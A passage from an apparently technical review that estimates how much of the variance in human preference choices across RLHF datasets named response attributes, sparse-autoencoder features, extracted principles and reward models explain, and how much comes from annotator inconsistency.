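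The strongest single feature raised the probability that a reply was chosen by only about 6 percentage points, from 50% to 56%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24. A prediction of 71% needs a gap of about 0.9, or nearly four such features favouring the same reply. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the strongest features, and truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen. Sharma and colleagues refitted the model six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time, and also tried removing individual features. Matching the user remained among the strongest features in all these checks, although authoritativeness sometimes had a larger effect.

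The held-out set had only 1,000 pairs, so the gap between 71.3% and 72% is well within the 95% margin of error of about ±2.8 points. Sharma and colleagues also chose the width of the prior by its held-out accuracy, apparently on the same pairs, which would make the reported accuracy slightly too high. They checked GPT-4's labels by hand but gave no error rate. Labels from Claude 2 led to similar conclusions.

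A more serious concern is that "better written", "more informative" and "more relevant" nearly mean "better". GPT-4's ratings on these features may all reflect one overall judgment of each pair, in which case the 71.3% partly measures how well GPT-4 predicts human choices. Asking GPT-4 which reply was better and adding its answer to the regression would help test this. The black box was also a weak comparison by later standards. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy was still rising with more data and larger models, so a model could predict more than 72% of choices from the text.

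### How much of the explainable variance this covers

A calibrated model with 71.3% accuracy explains at least (2 × 0.713 − 1)² = 18% of the variance in choices. If the original probabilities were poorly calibrated, replacing each with 71.3% for the favoured reply would still explain 18%. If a calibrated model's predictions were spread evenly between 7% and 93%, it would explain 24%.

Bai and colleagues reported average agreement of about 63% and called it poor. If that is the between-annotator agreement *A*, then annotators share 2*A* − 1 = 26% of the variance. The features would explain at least 70% of what any model could explain without knowing who the annotator is, and unnamed shared criteria would explain at most 8 percentage points. The remaining 74% of the variance would come from individual taste and from annotators' inconsistency between occasions.

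The 63% figure can't support such a striking result, because it measures agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers, and the calculation needs agreement among crowdworkers. If the two groups had different standards, crowdworkers would agree more with one another than with the researchers. The crowdworkers had also written the prompts and knew what they wanted, while the researchers had only the text.

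The sample was also small, at about 320 pairs, so the margin of error is about ±5 points and the explainable share could be anywhere between 15% and 37%. Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their preference model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. That test set included both helpfulness comparisons and attempts to provoke harmful replies, whereas Sharma and colleagues used only helpfulness comparisons.

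Most of these problems would make 63% too low, which would make the features look more complete than they are. Agreement rates from other projects give a sense of how much this matters. *Safe RLHF* (2023) measured agreement among crowdworkers who judged either overall quality or helpfulness alone. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, measured it among contractors, about 40 of whom OpenAI had hired after a screening test.

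| Source of the agreement rate | *A* | Explainable share | Part covered by an explained share of 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe RLHF*, overall preference | 61.7% | 23% | 78% |
| Bai and colleagues, researchers and crowdworkers | 63% | 26% | 70% |
| *Safe RLHF*, helpfulness only | 69.0% | 38% | 48% |
| InstructGPT, training contractors | 72.6% | 45% | 40% |
| InstructGPT, separate group of contractors | 77.3% | 55% | 33% |

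The borrowed agreement rates come from other responses and other people, so they can't replace the missing rate for HH-RLHF. Depending on which borrowed rate is used, an 18% explained share could be a third of what is explainable or more than three quarters of it. Having a second crowdworker judge a thousand of the HH-RLHF pairs would narrow this range considerably.

Early in Bai and colleagues' project, roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers let them decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, so the regression weights may largely reflect the habits of those few people.

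### When people score the attributes

Human scoring avoids relying on GPT-4's opinions but has its own problems. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers from four language models and from human-written references. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text contained any of ten types of error, including factual mistakes, repetition, irrelevance and refusing a reasonable request. A different group rated each text's overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Using separate groups prevented one person's general impression from influencing both sets of answers.

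Hosking and colleagues then regressed the quality ratings on the errors with a Lasso, a linear regression that sets weak weights to zero. Six of the ten error types kept a nonzero weight. Refusal lowered the rating most, much more than factual errors or inconsistency with the information in the request.

The four types that dropped out, which include harmful content and poor grammar, each appeared in fewer than 1% of texts, so the result is almost no evidence about whether people mind them. The small weight on factual errors is also ambiguous, since raters may not have cared about these errors or may not have noticed them. Hosking and colleagues carefully labelled some texts themselves and found that crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive text. These missed errors explain at least part of the small weight. The study reports weights for ratings of individual texts,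 not held-out accuracy for choices, so it doesn't provide an explained share to compare with the 18%.

*HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset of rated responses, appears to give a far higher figure. Annotators rated each response for helpfulness and four other attributes. The table shows how closely each attribute tracked helpfulness in this dataset and in the earlier HelpSteer dataset.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
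|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

A correlation of 0.94 means that correctness alone accounts for 89% of the variance in helpfulness ratings, but correctness wouldn't necessarily explain 89% of choices between two responses. Helpfulness is itself a rating, and annotators who have decided that a response is unhelpful may also mark down its correctness. The ratings also cover many prompts, and responses to different prompts may differ in quality much more than two responses to the same prompt.

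Coherence ratings varied less in HelpSteer2 because the responses came from stronger models and nearly all of them were coherent. This could explain the lower figure for coherence even if people cared about it just as much.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) added preference comparisons to the ratings, along with annotators' written reasons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a similar dataset, counted how often such reasons contain words associated with each attribute. Correctness came up in 49.4% of them, coherence in 49.5% and verbosity in 31.2%. These counts depend on how much annotators write. HelpSteer3-Preference limited reasons to one or two sentences. The reasons in HelpSteer2-Preference were more than twice as long and mentioned every attribute more often.

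Annotators gave verbosity as a reason in nearly a third of comparisons, although in HelpSteer2 verbosity had almost no correlation with helpfulness. The datasets differ, and a stated reason isn't necessarily the real one. Both results could still be true if people reject some responses for being too long and others for being too short. Length would then matter in both cases, but its average effect would be close to zero.

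### When developers state the principles

Developers sometimes write down what a good response should do before anyone compares responses. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) tested how far such principles determine which response is chosen. They took 21 principles from *Collective Constitutional AI*, such as being helpful, rejecting cruelty and protecting free speech. GPT-4o judged which of two responses better followed each principle, or that neither clearly did. They used 2,354 pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset.

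Buyl and colleagues classify a pair of responses as consensus when at least one principle favours one response and none favours the other, as conflict when principles favour different responses, and as indifference when no principle favours either. Conflict occurred in 15–20% of pairs. In cases of conflict or indifference, the principles give no clear answer and the annotator has to decide, which Buyl and colleagues compare to the discretion of judges.

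Where there was consensus among the principles, annotators went against it in 28.9% of cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Following the consensus would therefore predict about 71% and 86% of these choices, respectively.

Occasion noise, individual taste, a missing principle or a wrong judgment by GPT-4o can each produce a contradiction between a choice and the consensus, and the consensus may rest on a single principle that barely matters to the case. Buyl and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the contradictions arbitrary. The reward models they trained on the HH-RLHF choices went against the consensus in about 22% of cases. A reward model can't reproduce one annotator's momentary lapse on a new pair, so some of these contradictions probably follow a pattern in the data, while others will be the reward model's own mistakes.

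Where principles conflicted, the researchers applied the Bradley–Terry formula to principles instead of responses, giving each principle a priority instead of a reward. In the HH-RLHF data, no principle won all its conflicts, but rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty ranked highest. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom, as one might expect in data about avoiding harm.

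### Why a model can understate its own attributes

Attributes already on the list can account for part of what the predictions miss if their scores are noisy, if they affect choices only in combination, or if their effects change with the prompt.

**Noisy scores.** Suppose an attribute would explain 20% of the variance if someone measured it perfectly. In a linear regression, random measurement error reduces this share in proportion to the reliability of the measured difference, which is the fraction of its variance that is real. Differences are less reliable than the scores behind them. If each score has reliability ρ, and the scores of the two responses in a pair correlate at *c*, then

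$$\text{reliability of the difference} = \frac{\rho - c}{1 - c}$$

With ρ = 0.8 and *c* = 0.5, the reliability of the difference is only 0.6, so the attribute explains 12% instead of 20%. The missing 8 points become part of the residual. If another attribute on the list correlates with the badly measured one, some of the badly measured attribute's effect is attributed to it instead. For example, some of the effect of informativeness may be attributed to length.

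Annotators agree much more about some attributes than others. Hosking and colleagues measured their crowdworkers' agreement on each type of error with a coefficient that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. It was 0.94 for refusals, which are easy to spot, and 0.64 for factual errors, which take effort to check. Because the labels for factual errors are less reliable, regressions like theirs are likely to underestimate how much those errors affect preferences compared with refusals.

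*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests how well AI assistants support their users' agency, found even lower agreement. 468 crowdworkers assessed 900 responses, with about five assessments per response. On a similar scale, agreement between a single worker and the average of the others was 0.32, while agreement between OpenAI's o3 and the human average was 0.58. Language models may therefore be less noisy scorers than single crowdworkers, at least for an unfamiliar attribute like this one.

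Scoring errors can also make attributes seem to predict preferences better than they do, if the errors follow the scorer's general impression of the text. An attribute score with such errors will predict overall preference partly because it already reflects that preference. Hosking and colleagues tested for this by sometimes showing crowdworkers a text that the same language model had written for a different request. Being irrelevant doesn't make a text less factual or more self-contradictory, and the crowdworkers were told to judge facts regardless of the request. They still marked more factual errors and contradictions in the irrelevant texts.

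A weighted sum of attributes misses interactions because it gives each attribute the same effect whatever the others are. For example, another hundred words might improve an accurate answer and make a wrong one worse. The regression then estimates a small average effect for length and leaves the variation around that average unexplained.

The results in Oprea and Bâra's *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) look like strong evidence for interactions. They trained ten language models to predict the choices in HH-RLHF, first from the text alone and then with four added features: length, toxicity, refusal and similarity to the prompt. The best model's accuracy rose from 72% to 83%, and its AUC from 0.74 to 0.84, even though each feature was almost the same in chosen and rejected responses. Chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected responses 940, and the refusal rate was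 72–73% in both groups.

Oprea and Bâra conclude that the features work through their interactions. Their model contains a term that multiplies the features by its representation of the text, but they didn't test a version without that term, so the gain could have another source. The size of the gain is also hard to believe, because all four features come from text that the models already had as input. Annotator agreement also limits accuracy, and 83% accuracy is possible only if annotators agree at least 72% of the time. They may agree that often if the 63% agreement figure is as unreliable as it looks, but a leak of test data or a mismatch in procedure would also explain the 83%.

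The regression by Sharma and colleagues suggests that interactions matter less. The preference model could have used any combination of attributes in the text, yet it was hardly more accurate than a weighted sum. A cleaner test would compare a regression with a model that can combine attributes freely, using the same attribute scores for both.

**Weights that change with the prompt.** In a hypothetical dataset, every pair contains exactly one refusal. Half the prompts ask for something harmful, and the refusal has a reward advantage of 2, so it wins 88% of the time. The other half are ordinary requests, where the refusal has a disadvantage of 2 and wins 12% of the time. A regression on all the pairs would give refusal a weight of zero. A regression that let the weight depend on whether the request is harmful would explain 58% of the variance in choices.

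Similarly, in real data, Bai and colleagues found that preference models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and those trained mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance at judging helpfulness. A model that had learned nothing about the other quality would score at chance, so what earns a high score in one setting must often earn a low score in the other. Models trained on both kinds of data could judge both qualities, and larger models did so better. Oprea and Bâra found equal refusal rates across the whole of HH-RLHF, which may be because these opposing preferences cancel out, though a rate above 70% suggests that their detector also flagged responses that weren't refusals.

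The question annotators are asked also changes the weights. PKU-SafeRLHF records which response is better overall, which is more helpful and which is safer. When Buyl and colleagues ranked the principles by priority for each question, about 26% of pairs of principles changed order between "better" and "more helpful", and about 32% between "better" and "safer". Annotators asked only about overall quality must each decide how to balance helpfulness and safety, which may be why crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF* agreed less about overall preference than about either one alone.

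## Attributes extracted from the data

A list of attributes written in advance leaves out any that its writers didn't think of. The alternative is to collect the ways paired responses differ and then test which differences predict people's choices. The attributes then come from the data, although a language model, or less often a person, still has to put them into words.

Movva and colleagues built a method of this kind, called WIMHF, and applied it to seven datasets, including Arena, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. Among the others, PRISM contains conversations about values and controversial topics. In Community Alignment, people chose among four answers that one language model wrote to reflect different values. Preferences in the Reddit dataset are inferred from upvotes on comments, and Tulu 3 is a mixture of preference pairs for training language models.

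### From text to described features

WIMHF starts with an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Movva and colleagues use an OpenAI model that produces 1,536 numbers per text. Subtracting the embedding of response B from that of response A gives 1,536 numbers that describe how the two responses differ, but few of these numbers individually correspond to anything a person could name.

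A sparse autoencoder makes the difference readable. It is a small neural network that learns to summarize its input in a few numbers and to rebuild the input from that summary. In WIMHF the summary has 32 numbers, called features, and for a typical pair all but about four of them are zero, which is what "sparse" refers to. Leaving out constant terms,

$$z = \mathrm{keep}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(e_A - e_B)\big), \qquad \hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

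The matrix *W*<sub>enc</sub> turns the 1,536 numbers into 32, "keep" sets all but the largest few to zero, and *W*<sub>dec</sub> turns the result back into 1,536 numbers. Training adjusts both matrices to bring ê as close as possible to the original difference. With only about four features per pair, the reconstruction works best when each feature stands for a difference that recurs across many pairs, such as the use of headings and lists.

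Each feature can be positive or negative. A feature for headings and lists is positive if the structured answer about sleep is response A and negative if it is response B. Most sparse autoencoders allow only positive values, and Movva and colleagues found that such a network learned many concepts twice, once for each response. They also train the first eight features to reconstruct the difference between the responses without the others, which encourages a mix of broad and narrow features.

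The autoencoder never receives the annotators' choices, so its features show what a dataset could measure, whether or not anyone cares about it.

GPT-5 names a feature by reading five pairs with values in the top 5% and writing a short phrase for what separates the responses. It does this five times with different pairs. For each phrase, GPT-5 mini then reads 300 other pairs and marks which response fits the phrase better, or neither. The phrase's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values. Movva and colleagues keep the phrase with the highest fidelity and drop the feature from later analysis if the correlation is not statistically significant. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features pass.

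Finally, they regress the choices on each described feature while controlling for the difference in word count. In Arena, for example, the two responses differ in their use of headings, lists and bold text in 45% of pairs. At equal length, the response with more of this formatting wins 19 percentage points more often.

The test for descriptions is lenient. With 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, and the average fidelity is 0.33. Three outside machine learning researchers judged all 47 of the most predictive features they saw to be interpretable, but this shows only that the phrases were clear, not that they accurately describe what the features respond to.

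### How well the features predict choices

Movva and colleagues then used the features together to predict choices. They compared the result with a logistic regression on the raw embedding differences and with a reward model fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model from Meta. They give separate AUCs for five of the seven datasets, and the averages they report match those five.

| Dataset | 32 features | Raw embeddings | Reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain over chance |
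|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

On average, the features also achieve 84% of the raw embeddings' gain over chance. The results behind the headline figure of 67% range from near parity on Arena to less than a third on HH-RLHF.

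These AUCs also give a rough estimate of the share of variance explained. If a model's predictions are calibrated and spread evenly around 50%, that share is three times the square of its AUC gain. By this rule, the features explain about 12% of the variance on Arena and the reward model about 14%. On HH-RLHF, the features explain about 2% and the reward model about 25%. Averaged over the five datasets, the features explain about 10% and the reward model about 22%. The features therefore leave around 90% of the variance unexplained. At least 12 points of that follow some pattern in the text, since the reward model explains that much more.

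Even the 10% may overstate how much named attributes explain. The regression uses the features' numerical values, apparently including those of features without a reliable description. The descriptions have an average fidelity of 0.33, so someone who scored the responses from the descriptions alone could lose much of the information in those values.

### Where the rest of the signal goes

The average gap between the features and the reward model is 0.094 in AUC. About a third of it, 0.031, comes from the autoencoder's reduction of the embeddings to 32 features. The other 0.063 is the gap between the raw embeddings and the reward model. On PRISM the reduction lowers AUC by only 0.003, while on Reddit it accounts for nearly half of the gap.

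Extracting more features did not eliminate the first loss. Movva and colleagues tried 16, 32, 64 and 128, and AUC averaged over all seven datasets did not improve beyond 32. The extra features did capture more differences on Community Alignment, where the number of distinct, well-described features rose from 24 to 72 when the total went from 32 to 128.

Adding more features probably helped little for several reasons. The raw embeddings predict only slightly better, so a longer list had little room to improve on the shorter one. Many added features are narrower versions of existing ones, and splitting "uses lists" into bullet points and numbered lists improves prediction only if people feel differently about the two. The autoencoder also selects features that help reconstruct the difference between texts, and a large difference in wording can have little effect on which one people choose.

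Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, tested whether better feature selection would improve prediction. They applied the same kind of autoencoder to the choices of three language models instead of people's, on 27,734 pairs from Community Alignment, Arena and PRISM. Training 128 features and keeping the 32 that best predicted the choices raised AUC by only 0.01 to 0.02.

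The number 32 is not what holds the features back. A reward model condenses each response into a single number and still predicts better. Wedgwood and colleagues also trained a small neural network on the embeddings, with the choices as its target and a layer of 32 numbers just before the output:

| Source of the 32 features | AUC, three language-model judges | Features with a reliable description |
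|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.61–0.66 | 18 |
| Principal components | 0.63–0.67 | 4 |
| Network trained on the choices | 0.81–0.84 | 0–6 |

The embeddings came from the same OpenAI model that WIMHF uses. They evidently contain much more about these choices than a linear regression on their differences can extract, so information missing from the embeddings does not account for all of the 0.063.

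Wedgwood and colleagues attribute the improvement to nonlinearity, but their network also received the prompt, which the autoencoder did not, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The network's lead may also be somewhat inflated, because they split the data into training and test pairs separately for the network and the final regression, and they don't state that the splits match. If the splits differ, the test included pairs whose labels the network had already learned from.

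The prompt seems to matter more to human choices in HH-RLHF than in the other datasets. Adding terms that multiply the prompt's embedding by the response's embedding raised AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674, closing about a fifth of the gap to the reward model's AUC. The average improvement across datasets was under 0.01. Movva and colleagues suggest that a response often implies what the user asked for, which would explain why the prompt usually adds little.

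For language-model judges, the autoencoder's features achieved only 35% to 47% of the trained network's gain over chance. The shortfall can't be noise from inconsistent judging, because the network could predict that part of the judges' choices. At least for these judges, a large part of what the described features miss is regular behaviour that nobody has put into words.

The embeddings may lack information about whether an answer is correct, or at least represent it poorly, but the internal layers of a larger language model may contain it. *SparseRM* (2025) selected ten sparse features from layer 31 of Google's Gemma 2 9B for a benchmark of truthful answers. Four of them directly concerned whether a statement is right, including one described as "WRONG, untrue remarks".

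### What the 67% applies to

Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding questions, because correctness might dominate people's choices on those prompts and embeddings would probably not capture it. The 67% estimate therefore applies to subjective conversations. Including the removed prompts would widen a reward model's lead if the model can recognize correct answers.

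Some of the remaining comparisons are unusually clear-cut. On Reddit, the preferred comment needed at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. On PRISM, the test used only the best-ranked and worst-ranked responses in each turn. Clear-cut pairs are easier for every model to predict, so the residual looks smaller than it would in everyday comparisons. Upvotes also combine many readers' judgments, which averages out much of the individual taste and occasion noise. This may be why Reddit has the highest AUCs in the table.

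The reward model's accuracy is also a poor estimate of the highest accuracy possible. Movva and colleagues found that a larger version, with 8 billion parameters, was hardly more accurate on Community Alignment (68.7% against 68.6%), but other kinds of model might do better. In the study by Wedgwood and colleagues, language models that had received no training on these annotators' choices matched them 68% to 70.5% of the time, on data that included Community Alignment. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but similar accuracy without training suggests that neither kind of model has reached the limit. The choice of model also matters on HH-RLHF, where the best text-only model of Oprea and Bâra reached an AUC of 0.74 on their version of the data, compared with 0.789 here. A stronger reward model would lower the 67%. A weaker one would raise it, so Arena's 93% could partly reflect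 a reward model that learned little.

On HH-RLHF, the features' 30% seems to contradict Sharma and colleagues' 2023 finding that attributes chosen in advance performed about as well as a black box. Differences in measurement don't fully explain the gap, because a calibrated model with an AUC of 0.587 can be right at most 58.7% of the time on a balanced choice, far below the 71.3% that the chosen attributes achieved.

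The two studies differ in both data and scoring. WIMHF's version of HH-RLHF includes attempts to provoke harmful replies, which Sharma and colleagues left out. WIMHF derives its features from the responses alone, whereas GPT-4 read the whole conversation in the 2023 study. WIMHF also instructs GPT-5 to avoid vague descriptions such as "is helpful", which some of the 2023 attributes resembled. The black-box models were different too. A fair comparison would run both attribute models on the same pairs, against the same reward model.

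### Principles proposed by a language model

A language model can also propose attributes directly from the choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts with the choices and looks for a short list of principles, or constitution, that reproduces them. This reverses constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model judges responses by a written constitution.

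The algorithm shows a language model one pair of responses at a time, along with which one was chosen, and prompts it for principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each remaining principle to many pairs, voting for one response or marking the principle as irrelevant. The algorithm discards principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs or do not help reconstruct the choices, and ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect ones. Finally, a language model uses the top few principles to predict choices in new pairs.

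A short list of principles leaves so much unexplained because accurate principles tend to apply to few pairs, while widely applicable ones tend to be less accurate. On AlpacaEval, a dataset of 648 pairs with four annotators each, a principle favouring numbered lists was right 73% of the time where it applied, but it applied to only 12% of pairs. Guessing at random on the rest would give an overall accuracy of 53%. On Arena, a principle favouring overly long responses applied to 97% of pairs but was right in only 57% of them.

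Reconstruction accuracy also depends on the judge model's own preferences. GPT-4o predicted the AlpacaEval choices about as well without a constitution as with one. To isolate the effect of the principles, Findeis and colleagues reversed every label and extracted a new constitution. GPT-4o's predictions matched 34% of the reversed choices without the constitution and 61% with it. The principles evidently carried information from the reversed data, which mostly went against GPT-4o's own preferences.

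Findeis and colleagues describe a constitution as a "lossy" compression and acknowledge that a few principles may fail to reproduce some choices. Several constitutions may also fit the data equally well. Neither point shows whether the choices not reproduced were noise or followed other criteria.

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) used PRISM, AlpacaEval and Arena with six language models to study how much depends on the way a judge combines the principles. They also tested a refined version of the algorithm that drops weak principles early and rewrites borderline ones using cases where those principles succeeded and failed.

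| How the principles are combined | Accuracy on new pairs, original principles | Accuracy on new pairs, refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reads the list | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote of the principles | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Boosted decision trees | 61.3% | 64.6% |

Boosted trees, which can let a principle's effect depend on how the other principles vote, did hardly better than a simple majority of the same votes. This is some evidence that interactions among named attributes account for little of the residual. However, the votes were the trees' only input, so the trees couldn't adjust the principles to the prompt. With the refined principles, they were also right on 70.4% of the training pairs, which points to overfitting. With more data, they might find interactions that generalize.

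An accuracy of 64.6% corresponds to an explained share of at least 8.5%, close to the roughly 10% for WIMHF's features. Two quite different ways of extracting attributes leave about the same share unexplained, though the datasets only partly overlap.

Some of that residual comes from inconsistent scoring. When two language models both rated an original principle as relevant to a pair, they agreed on which response it favoured 72% of the time. The same model gave the same answer 81% of the time when asked again. This inconsistency makes a principle's effect look smaller than it is.

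Movva and colleagues compared the original algorithm with WIMHF by taking each method's top ten attributes on each of five datasets and regressing the choices on them, controlling for length. In separate regressions, 43 of WIMHF's 50 features were statistically significant, compared with 28 of the original algorithm's 50 principles. When both sets were included in the same regression, the counts were 34 and 21. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the principles did as well as the features in separate regressions and better in the joint one.

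The comparison somewhat favours WIMHF, because Movva and colleagues ranked its features by their effect with response length held equal, while the other algorithm ranks principles by net correct votes. The number of significant attributes also doesn't measure what share of the preferences they explain. But the joint regression shows that each method finds something the other misses. WIMHF's features tend to be specific, while the other algorithm's principles tend to be more general, such as answering the question directly.

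### Principal components and sparse reward models

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, each at right angles to the others. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to activations from the last layer of a reward model. For each of about 550,000 pairs of responses, some labelled by GPT models, the researchers subtract the rejected response's activations from the chosen one's. They then compute the principal components of these differences. Each component serves as a separate reward, and a weighted sum of them can represent a particular set of preferences. They call the result a decomposed reward model.

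The components were tested on comparisons grouped by criterion, using a model built on Google's Gemma 2B. A conventional single reward was right on 69% of the humour comparisons, while one component was right on 96%. The network's last layer therefore contained the relevant information, but the single reward gave it too little weight. Like refusals, humour helps in some situations and not in others, so its effect can end up in the residual even though the network represents it.

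Luo and colleagues then used five labelled comparisons per criterion to set the weights of 100 components, which raised average accuracy from 71% to 90%. Random directions weighted the same way reached up to 85%, so much of the improvement came from adapting the weights rather than from the choice of directions.

Using more than 100 of the 2,048 components brought no further improvement. Luo and colleagues leave open whether the last components are mostly noise or "meaningful subtleties". The plateau is consistent with either, because a handful of labelled comparisons is too few to weight two thousand components reliably. Components are also hard to name. In WIMHF's own tests, only 4.9 of 32 principal components could be described reliably, compared with 19.6 of the autoencoder's features.

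In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) put the autoencoder inside the reward model instead. They train the autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using 50 million passages of web text, and then compute the reward as a weighted sum of its features. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the autoencoder has 65,536 features, of which 192 are active for any one response. On RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models, their model scored 73.6, against 71.8 for a conventional reward model based on Llama 8B.

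This suggests that a weighted sum of features can predict as well as a black box. But RewardBench 2 covers areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety, and its scores don't measure the share of human choices explained. Zhang and colleagues also keep training the layers below the autoencoder on preference data, so much of the processing still happens in a black box before the features are computed. And 192 active features are much harder to interpret than four. GPT-4o described one feature as concerning communication, privacy and ethical considerations, yet the passages that activate it include a stock closing line inviting the user to ask more questions.

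## When the same annotator answers differently

The features that Movva and colleagues extracted explain about 10% of the variance in choices, and a reward model explains about 22%. No model could explain all of the rest, because people don't always give the same answer twice. Few preference datasets contain the repeated judgments needed to measure this inconsistency, called occasion noise, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) notes that such retests take time and money.

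### A retest after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest of preference comparisons. Its 87 participants compared answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. For each question, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote one answer using nine entries from the participant's personal memory profile and another without them. Participants could rate either answer "much better" or "slightly better", or the two "about the same". Personal information brought no clear advantage. Under ordinary instructions, people preferred the answer with memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%.

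Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of their comparisons again, without seeing their earlier choices.

| First judgment | Same answer preferred again | Self-agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

A self-agreement *R* of 68% implies that occasion noise makes up 64% of the variance in choices, but the sample is far too small to rely on that number. Even if the 75 repeats were independent, the 95% margin of error on *R* would be about ±11 points, which puts the noise anywhere between 43% and 85%. The real margin is probably wider because the repeats come from only ten people. The difference between "much" and "slightly" is plausible but could be due to chance in a sample this size.

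The handling of ties adds more uncertainty. All 75 comparisons had a preferred answer the first time, so the closest comparisons are missing, which raises *R*. But a repeat answered "about the same" apparently counts as a change, which lowers *R*. In the study's main data, 18% of judgments were ties. If 18% of the repeats were also ties, and people forced to choose would have split them evenly, *R* would be about 77% and the noise about 46%.

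The comparisons weren't typical either. A language model had screened 100 candidate pairs per participant and kept the 15 in which the memories made the biggest difference.

### Self-agreement is not the accuracy limit

The researchers also fitted an attribute model to the 291 comparisons in which participants had called one answer much better. They gave a language model some of the training comparisons, along with the participants' choices, and had it propose attributes that could explain those choices. Merging duplicates left twelve attributes. Three concerned memory (for example, whether an answer assumed more about the user than the question justified), and the other nine covered quality, framing and form. The researchers then set the weights by logistic regression and tested the model on participants who were not in the training data.

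| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the answer without memories | 55.0% |
| Skywork, an existing reward model, without the memories | 58.8% |
| Language-model judge | 58.1% |
| Language-model judge given the list of attributes | 59.6% |
| Attribute model, memory attributes only | 62.5% |
| Attribute model, other attributes only | 67.0% |
| Attribute model, all twelve | 72.8% |

The judge did only slightly better with the list than without it, so most of the attribute model's lead seems to come from learning how much weight these participants gave each attribute. More headings and greater length had the largest weights. The table doesn't show that attribute models outperform black-box models in general, because the reward model and the judge weren't trained on this study's choices.

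The attribute model could have almost 12 points left to gain, although *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes its 72.8% as approaching the self-agreement of 73.9%, which suggests that there is little left to predict. A model that always gives the likelier answer can be right more often than people repeat their own choices, just as it can exceed the agreement between annotators. By the formula given earlier, a self-agreement of 68% allows a best accuracy between 68% and 80%, and 73.9% allows up to 84.6%.

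Its results also suggest that people are much more consistent on some comparisons than on others. The model was right 88.8% of the time on the quarter of comparisons where it was most confident. That is possible only if people repeat their choices at least 80% of the time there. Its accuracy on the other three quarters was about 67%.

For these clear-cut comparisons, a self-agreement of 73.9% implies that occasion noise accounts for 52% of the variance. The attribute model explains at least about 20%, which leaves up to 28% for individual taste and unnamed shared criteria. The study can't separate those two, because each participant judged answers to their own questions and no second annotator saw them. On these figures, noise is about two thirds of the variance the attribute model leaves unexplained. Because the 73.9% comes from only 46 repeats, that share could be as low as a third or close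 to all of it.

### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

People can contradict themselves because they have no opinion or because their opinion depends on what comes to mind. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view on the question but wants to be cooperative or avoid seeming ignorant. The term comes from research on public opinion, where Philip Converse found in 1964 that people's answers on several political issues correlated only weakly over time. A constructed preference is a judgment that someone forms when asked, based on whichever considerations stand out. It reflects something the person cares about, but a different wording or a different day may bring other considerations to mind.

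Ghafouri and colleagues found apparent examples of both in PRISM, where people score chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That answer could seem balanced or evasive.

To see how often annotators contradict themselves, the researchers looked for pairs of near-duplicate items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 near-duplicate pairs (19.9%) had a gap that large. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%) did.

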